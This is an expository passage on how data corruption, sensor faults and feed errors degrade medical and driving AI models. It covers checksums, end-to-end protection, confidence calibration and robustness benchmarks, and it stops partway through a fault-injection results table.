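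### Storage corruption and miscalculation

Storage corruption changes a value that was correct when the computer saved it. Many servers have error-correcting memory, which typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can repair one flipped bit in each group. Disks need their own checks. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises two early measurements. In 2007, the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes of data over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. At that rate, a one-petabyte hospital archive would contain about 1.3 megabytes of bad data. The storage company NetApp recorded more than 400,000 checksum mismatches on 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months. About 30,000 of them were found only by scrubbing, in which the system rereads old data to check for damage. Without scrubbing, an error in an archived scan could go unnoticed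 for years, until a doctor or a model compares the scan with a new one.

A flipped bit does more damage in a compressed file. In a JPEG, it can make the software misread the codes that follow, so the rest of the picture may shift sideways or change brightness. A truncated file can also pass as valid, because some image software fills the missing part with uniform grey and reports no error.

Checks on memory and disks don't catch miscalculations, because the value is already wrong when the processor produces it. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. One machine sometimes calculated a size of zero for valid files, so the program skipped them and they went missing from the database. The machine's logs contained no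 sign of a problem.

The fault looked random while the program spread its work over many machines and processor cores. When the engineers ran it on a single core, the same inputs failed every time. Core 59 correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^52 as 142, but gave 0 instead of 156 for 1.1^53. Other errors were harder to spot, such as a result of 32,809 for 1.1^107, which is 22% above the correct value of 26,854. To find the faulty instruction, the team had to reduce 430,000 lines of machine-level code to a 60-line test.

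Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent errors. In 2025, Meta estimated about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers traditionally worried about, such as those caused by cosmic rays. Meta attributes the increase to the denser circuits in modern chips. The estimate doesn't measure how often a faulty device miscalculates. One faulty core, core 59, gave correct results for most inputs.

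All these rates come from data centres, not from cars or hospitals. A car's computer uses different chips and is exposed to more heat and vibration, but it may have protection that a server lacks, such as paired cores that repeat each calculation and compare the results, so its rate could be higher or lower. A hospital's servers are more like Meta's. If the rate of one in a thousand applied to them, a hospital with 50 servers would have about a 5% chance of having at least one faulty server.

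Bit flips can also corrupt the model's stored parameters, so that it gives a wrong answer to a correct input. In an experiment Meta reported in 2024, one flipped bit in the parameters of a recommendation model's final component made 0.4% of the outputs wrong.

Corrupted training data does more lasting harm because the model learns from it. A few random flips among thousands of images may make little difference, but a systematic error teaches the model a false relationship. Suppose an export script halves every glucose value from one hospital. Test data from the same script contain the same error, so the model performs well in testing but fails on correct values in use. Hardware can also miscalculate during training. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues trained language models on 15 data-centre machines with known silent faults and on healthy ones.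 During the main training, models on both kinds of machine had similar error, though their parameters drifted apart. In later fine-tuning, the error rose sharply on some faulty machines, in some cases ruining the model.

### Dropped, repeated and late frames

A video stream can go wrong even if every picture in it is correct. To estimate how fast an object is approaching, a vehicle can divide its change in position by the time between two frames. Suppose the camera delivers 10 frames per second and the car ahead gets 1 metre closer in each, a closing speed of 10 metres per second. If the system repeats a frame in place of a new one, the estimate falls to zero. The next new frame shows the car 2 metres closer after 0.1 seconds, so the estimate jumps to 20 metres per second. A dropped frame causes the same jump if the software assumes 0.1 seconds have passed when the true interval was 0.2.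 Tracking software usually smooths its estimates, which makes the jump smaller but spreads the error over several frames.

Camera pictures can freeze or go blank in production cars. NHTSA (2025) describes the recall of 1,024,407 Toyota, Lexus and Subaru vehicles in which a software error could freeze or blank the rear camera's picture in reverse. The freeze lasted up to 1.8 seconds and occurred when the driver shifted into reverse shortly after starting the car, according to Car Dealership Guy's *Toyota is recalling over 1 million vehicles due to faulty rear cameras* (2025). At 5 km/h, the car covers 2.5 metres in that time. In a 2026 recall, described in Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*, the picture stayed blank for up to 11 seconds. A driver will notice a blank screen at once, but a frozen view of an empty driveway looks the same as a live one. Both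 recalls concerned the driver's display, so they don't show how a perception model responds to such faults.

### Compression, resizing and image metadata

Lossy compression makes a file smaller by discarding detail. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. With a step of 20, a strength of 31 becomes 40 and a strength of 9 becomes 0. Faint, fine patterns therefore vanish first, which may erase signs of the tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of breast cancer.

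Resizing removes detail too. On a chest X-ray that is 43 centimetres and 3,000 pixels wide, an 8-millimetre lung nodule spans about 56 pixels. When the image is shrunk to 224 pixels wide, the nodule spans about 4. A model can learn to work with such images if its training images went through the same steps. Errors arise when those steps change after training, for example when a software update raises the compression level or switches from averaging neighbouring pixels to keeping only every thirteenth one. Each image still has the expected dimensions and format, so checks of those properties don't catch the change.

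Wrong metadata can change the meaning of correct pixels. CT software converts each stored number to Hounsfield units by multiplying it by a slope and adding an intercept, both read from the DICOM file. The intercept is often −1024, but some scanners use −1000. If a script always assumes −1024, every value from those scanners comes out 24 units too low. An adrenal growth that should measure 30 Hounsfield units then measures 6 and could pass as benign.

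Another DICOM field gives the distance between pixels. A nodule 8 pixels wide measures 5.6 millimetres at a spacing of 0.7 millimetres, but 8 millimetres if the software falls back on a default of 1 millimetre. This error can lead to unnecessary follow-up, because guidelines often recommend no routine follow-up for a nodule smaller than 6 millimetres.

### Units, codes and hospital data feeds

Hospital databases identify tests and diagnoses by codes, and a model's developers have to list the codes that correspond to each input. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes a deployment in which blood pressure alone had around ten variables, distinguished by the type of measurement and the patient's position. If the hospital later adds or retires a code, the list is out of date.

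Control Tower, a model used at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, predicts which inpatients need palliative care. It uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024) report a gradual fall in the number of tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Doctors were still ordering the test, but the laboratory had adopted a new code that was absent from the training data, so the model did not receive those results. The team fixed the fault in July 2021 by linking the new code to the troponin input.

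Doctors order troponin when they suspect heart damage, so such a model can learn that patients without a result tend to have healthier hearts. The coding fault could therefore have made some heart patients look less ill than they were. Faust and colleagues could not measure the loss of accuracy because they had not collected data on which patients received palliative care.

Their error log lists other interruptions. In January 2022, a nightly database update ran late and caused errors in the morning scores. In November 2022, a change to the structure of a diagnosis code table broke one of the model's queries. The model originally recalculated a patient's score whenever new laboratory values arrived, but this overloaded the hospital's systems, so the team switched to updating scores every four hours. Between updates, a score could be based on outdated data.

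In Britain, a similar error may have lasted seven years. The QRISK2 formula estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. In 2016, the software company TPP found that its record system for general practitioners (GPs) mapped some medical codes to the wrong QRISK2 inputs. The UK regulator of medicines and medical devices (MHRA, 2016) said that the affected scores could be too high or too low and that the overall risk to patients was low. TPP disabled the tool until it had fixed the fault. A notice published by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, dates the possible errors back to 2009, and Digital Health reported that up to 270,000 patients were affected (*QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, 2016).

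The formula was correct, and scores were unaffected if the doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's data. Comparing a few scores from typed data with scores from automatically entered data could therefore have exposed the fault.

These errors last because the systems appear to keep working. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed a computer scientist who had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. A researcher noticed by chance that the data made no sense. This is one anonymous account, but *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* also names changed codes as a common cause of defects in software that alerts clinicians, and notes that missing alerts can go undetected for long periods. *Assessment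 of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a review of delays in the US health system for veterans, found that retired radiology codes had failed to trigger notifications.

People notice missing data more quickly when it interrupts their work. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes infusion pumps that normally filled in the drug rate from the electronic order. After software upgrades, the rate field stayed empty more than 900 times in two weeks. Staff reported the problem, but a model that accepts missing values would have kept running.

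The accuracy lost to such mismatches is hard to isolate. In *DEPLOYR*, a trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results, the AUC was generally several percentage points lower on live data than on historical data. *DEPLOYR* suggests imperfect mapping between the two data sources as one cause, along with data drift and inputs that were not available in time. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing a model's performance whenever an input's mapping changes.

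### How the checks work

A checksum is a short number calculated from the data. The sender attaches it, the receiver calculates it again, and a mismatch means something has changed. Adding up the bytes would miss two swapped bytes, so engineers usually use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number without carrying or borrowing, and attaches the remainder.

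For example, a sender with the message 1101 and the divisor 1011 appends three zeros to get 1101000, divides, and obtains the remainder 001, so it transmits 1101001. If noise flips the third bit, the receiver gets 1111001. It divides 1111000 by 1011, obtains 111 instead of 001, and rejects the message. A CRC with n bits misses roughly one in 2^n random corruptions, which is one in 256 for 8 bits and one in 4.3 billion for 32.

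A sequence counter catches errors in the order of messages. The sender numbers the messages, and the receiver compares each number with the last. An increase of one means the message is in order, no change means it is a repeat, and a larger jump means some messages are missing. Because the field is small, the count soon restarts, so a counter with 16 values cannot detect the loss of exactly 16 messages in a row.

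To detect old data, the receiver subtracts each measurement's timestamp from the current time and rejects data older than a set limit. This works only if the sensor's and receiver's clocks agree. A timeout detects missing data. If frames are due every 100 milliseconds, the receiver might report a fault after 250 milliseconds without one. A shorter timeout detects the fault sooner but causes more false alarms when the network is busy.

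### End-to-end protection in vehicles

Vehicle networks have their own checksums, but these protect data only on the cable. If a gateway between two networks corrupts a message in its memory, it calculates a valid checksum for the corrupted version and sends it on. End-to-end protection catches such errors. The industry standard for it is the *E2E Protocol Specification* from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software.

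The sending computer adds control data, typically a CRC, a counter and a message-type identifier, before the message enters the lower layers of software and the network. The receiving computer checks all three after the message has passed through the whole chain. According to Docs.rs' *autosar-e2e 0.6.2*, the documentation of an open-source version, the CRC detects corruption, the counter detects lost, repeated or disordered messages, and the identifier detects wrongly addressed ones. The protocol then passes the result to the receiving application, which must decide how to respond.

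AUTOSAR restricts the method to messages that arrive at roughly regular intervals, because otherwise the receiver cannot distinguish a lost or late message from one that was never sent. The specification also leaves the carmaker to show that the chosen CRC and counter are strong enough for the network.

Even a perfect implementation covers only what happens between the two ends:

| Fault | Checksum | Counter | Timeout |
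|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flipped on the way | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Frozen frame, sent again unchanged | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Feed stops | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Fails |
| Processor miscalculates before sending | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Misaligned LiDAR | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Whether a counter catches a frozen frame depends on where the counter is added. If the camera numbers each frame at capture, a repeated frame has an old number. If software further along numbers each outgoing message, the old picture gets a new number, and often a new timestamp too. Comparing the pixels of successive frames can still reveal the repeat, since random noise makes two real frames differ even when the scene is still.

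The misaligned LiDAR passes because its data arrive exactly as the sensor sent them.

### Checks on medical images and records

Several properties of a medical image file can reveal missing or altered data. An uncompressed CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels at 16 bits must contain 524,288 bytes of pixel data, so counting the bytes reveals a truncated file. Each slice also records its position in the body. If three slices of a scan never arrive, the remaining files are intact, but their positions show a gap. Software that ignores the positions and stacks the slices evenly would make the reconstructed anatomy too short. Another DICOM field records whether the image has ever undergone lossy compression.

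None of these checks would detect a changed pixel, although DICOM's optional digital signatures would. A hospital can also calculate a hash, a long checksum, when an image first arrives and compare it later. It should hash the pixels separately from the rest of the file, because a legitimate correction to the patient's name would change the hash of the whole file. A matching hash shows only that the pixels are the same as on arrival, so the images taken with the mismatched calibration file at MD Anderson would have passed.

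For laboratory results, software can require a unit with every number and reject any unit it cannot convert. Unknown test codes are harder to check, because a hospital uses thousands of codes that a given model doesn't need, and a new code for a test it does need, such as troponin, looks no different from those.

Timeouts are also difficult to set, since a patient may have no blood test for a day because nobody ordered one. The feed as a whole is more regular than any one patient's results, so a hospital that normally receives 400 troponin results a day can raise an alarm if only 40 arrive. This is a simple form of the statistical monitoring that a later section covers.

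## Why does a model give a confident answer to a corrupted input?

A model is a mathematical function that returns an output for any input of the right size and type. A chest X-ray model that takes a 224 by 224 grid of numbers will return a finding for a sharp image, an image from a badly calibrated detector, or pure static. Nothing in the calculation tests whether the numbers came from working equipment.

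The confidence score doesn't test this either. A typical classifier calculates a raw score z for each answer on a fixed list, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The model's probabilities always add up to 100%, so they only compare the listed answers, which do not include a faulty detector. Suppose the model gives an image a raw score of 2 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia", which makes it 88% confident of pneumonia. If a contrast error happens to double both scores, to 4 and 0, the confidence rises to 98% even though the image is worse.

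An object detector in a car can also return an empty list. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, warn that a badly degraded image may produce few or no detections, so an empty list does not prove that the road is clear. A pedestrian the detector misses has no confidence score. Misses can be the main type of error. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which a detector trained on one set of driving images and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects.

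### Why a small error can matter more than a large one

If a small error δ enters the input x, the model's output f changes by approximately

Δf ≈ ∇f(x) · δ = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) δ_i

The gradient ∇f lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each input. An input error therefore affects the output in proportion to both its size and the model's sensitivity to that input.

A hypothetical model estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital. It adds up weighted inputs to get a score s, then calculates the risk as 1/(1 + e^(−s)). One input is lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and its weight is 0.6 per mmol/L. A patient with a lactate of 4.0 has a score of 0, so the calculated risk is 50%. If the data feed loses the lactate result and the software fills in a normal value of 1.0, the score falls by 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.8 and the calculated risk drops to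 about 14%. Nothing looks wrong, because a lactate of 1.0 and a risk of 14% are both common in real patients.

If the same model weights heart rate at 0.01 per beat per minute, a reading that is 40 beats per minute too high raises the score by only 0.4 and the risk to 60%, so this error does much less harm even though it looks more dramatic on a chart.

The pattern of errors across an image also affects how much the model's output changes. Suppose each of n pixels has an error of size e, and the output's gradient with respect to each pixel has size g. Random errors partly cancel, so the output typically changes by about √n × g × e. If every error pushes the output the same way, the change is n × g × e, which is 224 times as large for a 224 by 224 image. An accidental fault is unlikely to produce this worst case, but the effects of a calibration error that shifts many pixels together may cancel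 less than those of random noise.

Tests on real systems also show that which input is corrupted can matter more than how much of it is. *FlowCalib* (2026) compares four driving detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data. For the same misalignment between the two sensors, accuracy fell mainly when the LiDAR was out of place, because the detectors rely on it to locate objects. *PredVLA* (2026) describes a test in which a robot arm's developers replaced some observations with ones from an unrelated run. Replacing half of the camera observations changed the success rate by less than five percentage points in each of three groups of tasks. Replacing a quarter of the readings of the arm's own position lowered the success rate by 4, 6 and 50 points.

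The gradient formula holds only for small errors. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026) trained models to outline brain tumours on MRI scans of 60 simulated patients. Each outline was scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared with the true outline divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. The better model scored 0.986 at the second of five noise levels, 0.486 at the third and 0.089 at the fifth. Its good results under mild noise therefore did not predict the sharp drop at the next level.

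### How preprocessing hides a fault

Normalisation often rescales an image by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If an X-ray image has a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 200, a pixel of 1200 becomes 1. If the detector loses a fifth of its sensitivity, the mean falls to 800, the standard deviation to 160 and the pixel to 960, which normalisation still converts to 1. This protects the model's answer but removes the evidence that the detector is failing, so monitoring the detector requires data from before this step.

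Normalisation can also spread a fault to working pixels. If a tenth of the pixels in the original image die and read 0, the mean falls to 900 and the standard deviation rises to about 355. A working pixel that reads 1000, which was normalised to 0 before the fault, is now normalised to 0.28.

Filling in missing values turns an obvious gap into an ordinary number. The invented risk model gives different answers depending on the method:

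| Value used for lactate | mmol/L | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 1.0 | 14% |
| Median of all patients | 1.8 | 21% |
| Patient's previous result | 2.5 | 29% |
| True value | 4.0 | 50% |

All three substitutes make the patient look healthier because the lost result was unusually high, and the error matters most for patients with such high results.

Developers can add an input that marks a value as missing, but this works only if values go missing for the same reasons as in the training data. As with troponin, the model can learn that untested patients tend to be healthier. If a broken feed then makes very sick patients look untested, the model underestimates their risk. A safer method is to calculate the risk for several plausible values. If lactate could be anywhere from 1.0 to 4.0, the risk is between 14% and 50%, and a doctor who sees that range has a reason to look for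 the missing result.

Smoothing over time can make an obvious error subtle. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 80, a loose electrode produces a single reading of 160, and the software averages the last eight readings. The average rises to 90 and stays there for eight readings. A nurse would probably dismiss a single reading of 160 as false but find a steady 90 plausible.

### How errors grow or fade on the way to a decision

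In a car, tracking software links the detections in successive frames, and a planner uses the tracks to decide when to brake or turn. Tracking can absorb brief errors. Suppose the tracker drops a pedestrian after three missed frames in a row. If the detector misses one frame in ten at random, the chance that it misses any particular three in a row is one in a thousand. But if a camera running at 10 frames per second drops out for half a second, it loses five frames in a row, and the tracker drops the pedestrian.

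When a perception model is wrongly confident, its errors have a larger effect on the planner that uses its output. Suppose a planner considers a lane equally likely to be clear or blocked, and the perception model then classifies it as clear with 99% confidence. The planner's estimate that the lane is clear rises to 99%. If corruption has cut the model's real accuracy to 60%, the estimate should be only 60%. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) describes planners that account for the perception model's uncertainty. They handled noisy images well overall, but the uncertainty check missed some wrong predictions, which caused larger errors in the planner's estimate of its surroundings.

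*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) measured which perception errors lead to collisions. In 18,356 simulated runs, a car had to cross a junction through gaps between five cars that had right of way. In just over half of the runs, the team altered the information that perception passed to the control software. Collisions occurred in about 1% of the unaltered runs.

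| Error in the perception output | Odds of a collision, compared with unaltered runs |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| Phantom car | 2.2 times |
| Delay of about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 times |
| Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

The wrong distances still reduced the gap between the cars, and their effect on collisions is too uncertain to call them harmless. The simulation used only one junction and a deliberately simple control program, so another planner could be more sensitive to wrong distances than to missed cars.

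### Does confidence fall when the input is corrupted?

It often does, so a sudden rise in uncertainty is a useful warning. Steady confidence, however, is poor evidence that the input is sound.

One way researchers test this is to measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They group the model's answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. The result is called the expected calibration error, which is unrelated to sensor calibration. A model that is always 90% confident but right 75% of the time has an error of 15 percentage points.

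The other way is to test whether uncertainty separates bad cases from good ones, using the AUC introduced earlier. Here the AUC is the probability that a random bad case has higher uncertainty than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

In some studies, a model's uncertainty remained a useful sign of error or corrupted input. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal ran their model 30 times on each image with random parts of the network switched off, then calculated the uncertainty of the averaged output. This uncertainty separated failed outlines from successful ones with an AUC of 0.992 after a contrast change and 0.843 under noise. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), noise cut one model's accuracy on handwritten digits to 48%, but its uncertainty still distinguished noisy images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.934. *Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints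 to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics* (2026) reports that the correlation between a body-movement model's uncertainty and its error stayed at about 0.59 with input noise of up to 30 millimetres. In *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025), uncertainty rose with noise.

Local damage gave worse results. When Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal blanked out patches of the scan, the AUC was 0.293, so the failed outlines tended to look more certain than the successful ones. This may be because a blank patch hides the tumour and looks like ordinary background. The AUC was even lower for blurred scans, but too few of those outlines failed for a reliable estimate.

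Mild corruption is also hard to detect from a model's confidence. Becker and colleagues tried to separate clean everyday photographs from corrupted ones using an object detector's confidence. The AUC was only 0.53 at the mildest of five corruption levels and 0.78 at the worst. A separate monitor (a type of tool covered in a later section) reached 0.89 and 0.97.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera detector and a LiDAR detector for driving under ten kinds of corruption. Corruption widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.6% to 13.0% for the camera and from 15.5% to 22.5% for the LiDAR. Adjusting the confidence scores with a formula fitted to clean data narrowed the gap. The best standard adjustment cut it to 3.0% for the camera and 1.9% for the LiDAR on clean data, but only to 7.4% and 7.1% on corrupted data. Making the adjustment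 depend on how familiar each object looked reduced the gap on corrupted data slightly further, to 7.2% and 6.9%.

The size of the problem depends on the model. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), YOLO detectors kept the gap within 3 percentage points in every weather condition, while another detector, DETR, had the largest gap. That test involved weather rather than faulty equipment.

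An input fault can make a diagnostic model's probabilities wrong even when the model still ranks patients correctly. If a fault lowers every patient's estimated risk by 20 percentage points, the ranking stays the same, but a patient at 60% drops to 40%, below a referral threshold of 50%. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in tests of 15 medical image models on images altered by blur, noise, compression, reduced contrast and cropping. On skin images, two of the models still ranked cases well while their calibration errors grew by 11 and 9 percentage points. On photographs of the retina, one model's calibration error grew by 13 points on average and by 42 in the worst case. On chest X-rays, the maximum increase was 4 points.

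Models that answer questions about images show the same weakness. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them under 19 kinds of corruption. About 23% of the answers that had been correct became wrong, but the uncertainty of those answers rose by an average of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study used questions chosen for their sensitivity to corruption, so ordinary images would probably produce fewer such errors. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), corruption barely changed most models' accuracy on one set of driving questions, but their confidence became a less reliable guide to which answers were correct.

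### Training on corrupted data

Developers can make a model less sensitive to faults by adding corrupted copies of the training images while keeping the correct labels. The gradient formula explains why this helps. If random noise with variance σ² enters every input, the average squared error of the output becomes approximately

(f(x) − y)² + σ² ‖∇f(x)‖²

where y is the correct answer. Training reduces the whole expression, so it favours models with smaller gradients, which respond less to noise.

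The method protects best against the corruptions the developers thought of. A risk model trained with randomly deleted lactate values may still work when a result is missing, but that training doesn't prepare it for a result in the wrong unit. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal trained their tumour models on simulated scans that already varied in noise and contrast, but the only altered copies they added were flipped or rotated. The models still failed badly on test scans with heavy extra noise or a strong contrast change. The team did not train a second version on scans corrupted in these ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much that would have helped.

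Some evidence suggests that training on artificial corruption prepares a system for real corruption. When Becker and colleagues added artificial weather to their monitor's training data, its AUC for recognising real bad weather on one driving dataset rose from 0.69 to 0.72 for heavy snow, from 0.77 to 0.82 for dense fog and from 0.79 to 0.87 for heavy rain. The monitor became better at detecting bad images, but this did not improve the detection of objects in them.

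A related method trains a model to rely less on a sensor when its data look uncertain. *UP-Fuse* (2026) describes a system that does this for cameras. The system performed better when a camera failed or drifted out of alignment, but it has no equivalent protection against severe LiDAR faults, such as ghost points or missing echoes.

Training cannot restore information that a fault has destroyed. If compression erases a small lung nodule but the image is still labeled "nodule", the model can only learn to guess from the rest of the image. Sui and colleagues suggest that training should reward appropriate confidence as well as the correct answer. Ignoring a fault also conflicts with reporting it. Becker and colleagues point out that a detector learns to ignore changes in image quality, while a monitor has to respond to them, so they kept the two separate in their main experiments.

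## How much accuracy do driving systems lose, and does combining sensors protect them?

Researchers measure the harm from a sensor fault in two ways. They can feed corrupted recordings to a perception model and count how many objects it still finds, or they can let a complete driving system drive with the fault and count its dangerous mistakes. The first method takes fewer resources and covers more models, but the second measures driving safety more directly and sometimes gives different results.

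### How detection is scored

Many of the model tests use nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from a car with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. A detector draws a 3D box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that get a box. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over ten object types, on a scale from 0 to 100.

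In nuScenes, a box is correct if its centre is within a set distance of a real object's centre, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. KITTI, an older dataset, requires a car's box to overlap the true one by 70%. At 50 metres, the half-degree LiDAR rotation described earlier shifts a car's box sideways by 0.44 metres, which is within every nuScenes limit. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the overlap is (1.8 − 0.44)/(1.8 + 0.44), or 61%, so the same box is a miss under KITTI's rule.

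A second nuScenes score, NDS, gives half its weight to mAP and half to the quality of the correct boxes:

NDS = 0.5 × mAP + 0.1 × Σ (1 − min(1, e_i))

Here mAP runs from 0 to 1, and the five errors e_i cover position, size, direction, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. The results below use a scale from 0 to 100.

### Sensor faults and weather in the 2023 benchmark

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applied 27 artificial corruptions to public driving data, each at five severity levels. The table gives mAP on nuScenes, averaged over the five levels, for one model of each type. The detectors are several years old, so the pattern is more useful than the exact scores.

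| Corruption | LiDAR only (CenterPoint) | Cameras only (BEVFormer) | Both (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| **Sensor and pipeline faults** | | | |
| Fewer LiDAR points | 58.6 | – | 67.8 |
| LiDAR crosstalk | 56.6 | – | 67.3 |
| Random errors in LiDAR points | 45.8 | – | 60.6 |
| Narrower LiDAR field of view | 20.8 | – | 27.2 |
| Camera noise | – | 15.0 | 64.4 |
| Wrong data on the car's own motion | 11.0 | – | 27.6 |
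| Camera and LiDAR misaligned | – | – | 68.4 |
| One sensor stuck on an old frame | – | – | 49.0 |
| **Weather** | | | |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 |
| Rain | 56.1 | 25.0 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 54.2 | 41.7 | 64.4 |

Most sensor faults do little harm to BEVFusion, but a few are disastrous. The model averages 61.8 under the ten corruptions that Dong and colleagues class as sensor-level and 61.9 under the four weather conditions. The sensor average is misleading because one fault, the narrowed field of view, pulls it down. Under the other nine, the model averages 65.6, a loss of only 4%.

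The worst faults distort where things are or remove whole regions. The car moves during the fraction of a second a LiDAR takes to complete a scan, so software shifts the points to compensate. Small random errors in the car's estimate of its own motion spoil this correction. They cut CenterPoint's score by 81% and BEVFusion's by 60%, even though the LiDAR worked correctly.

Misalignment between camera and LiDAR roughly halved the scores of two other fusion models on KITTI, from 85.9 to 43.0 for Focals Conv and from 82.7 to 35.1 for EPNet, though it seems harmless in the table. Both models attach image information to individual LiDAR points, so a wrong calibration matches a point on a car with the image of the road beside it. KITTI's stricter scoring may also contribute. Dong and colleagues simulated the misalignment by altering the calibration matrices and left the LiDAR points in place, so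 a model that took its distances from the LiDAR could still score well. On a real car, a bent LiDAR bracket would also put the points in the wrong positions.

### Newer tests and combined faults

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six camera-LiDAR detectors on 16 corruptions. Six of these combine a camera fault with a LiDAR fault, and only two, fog and snow, are weather conditions. Averaged across the corruptions, BEVFusion kept 55% of its clean detection score (NDS), and the best model, CMT, kept 67%. Four models that map lanes and crossings kept 50% to 56% of their clean scores.

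These figures are for severe damage. The simulated camera failure removed two, four or five of the six cameras, and the simulated LiDAR failure removed 8, 16 or 20 beams. Even so, losing cameras or camera frames alone did little harm. Losing beams did much more harm, and losing both cameras and beams was among the worst cases. Frozen frames had little effect at a probability of 20% or 40%, but accuracy fell sharply at 60%. A test limited to mild timing faults would therefore have missed this drop.

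Dong and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on clean data generally also had higher accuracy on corrupted data. Liu and colleagues measured the share of its clean-data score that each model kept, and found no strong link between that share and accuracy on clean data. IS-Fusion, the most accurate model on clean data, kept 62% of its score, a smaller share than CMT, which ranked third on clean data. Both findings can hold because a model can lose a larger share of its score than others and still have the highest score on corrupted data.

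Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, give separate scores for each fault on another benchmark, MultiCorrupt. Their version of BEVFusion had a clean NDS of 70.3:

| Fault | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost LiDAR beams | 63.4 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Camera and LiDAR misaligned | 58.4 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| Camera and LiDAR out of step in time | 62.8 | 53.9 | 46.8 |

Mild misalignment lowered this model's score by 17%, while a model of the same name lost almost nothing on average across all severities in Dong and colleagues' test. The benchmarks simulate the fault differently, so a claim that a detector "tolerates misalignment" means little without the angle, the direction and the sensor that moved.

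### FADE: faults in a complete driving system

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether sensor faults would make a car crash, which a detection score can't show. Using a method they call FADE, they injected 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of LiDAR fault into Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which has run in commercial self-driving services. Apollo processes camera and LiDAR data with separate models and then combines the results.

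For each fault, the team generated 100 simulated scenarios on motorways, city streets and junctions, with other vehicles and pedestrians. Apollo first drove each scenario without the fault, then repeated it with the fault only if the first run was safe. This excluded scenarios that Apollo would have handled badly anyway. Safety violations were colliding, obstructing another road user, speeding, running a red light, or failing to reach a destination that the fault-free car had reached.

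A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, varied the size of each fault. It started with random settings, such as the angle of a deflected sensor. It kept the settings that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its fault-free path, then combined and altered them to produce new ones. Apollo failed a scenario if more than five of the settings tried caused a violation. The team repeated the experiment ten times, and the table gives the average results for damage and wear inside the sensors.

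| Equipment fault | Scenarios with violations, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Camera: broken lens | 34.2 |
| Camera: colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 |
| Camera: blur | 25.0 |
| Camera: deflected | 0.6 |
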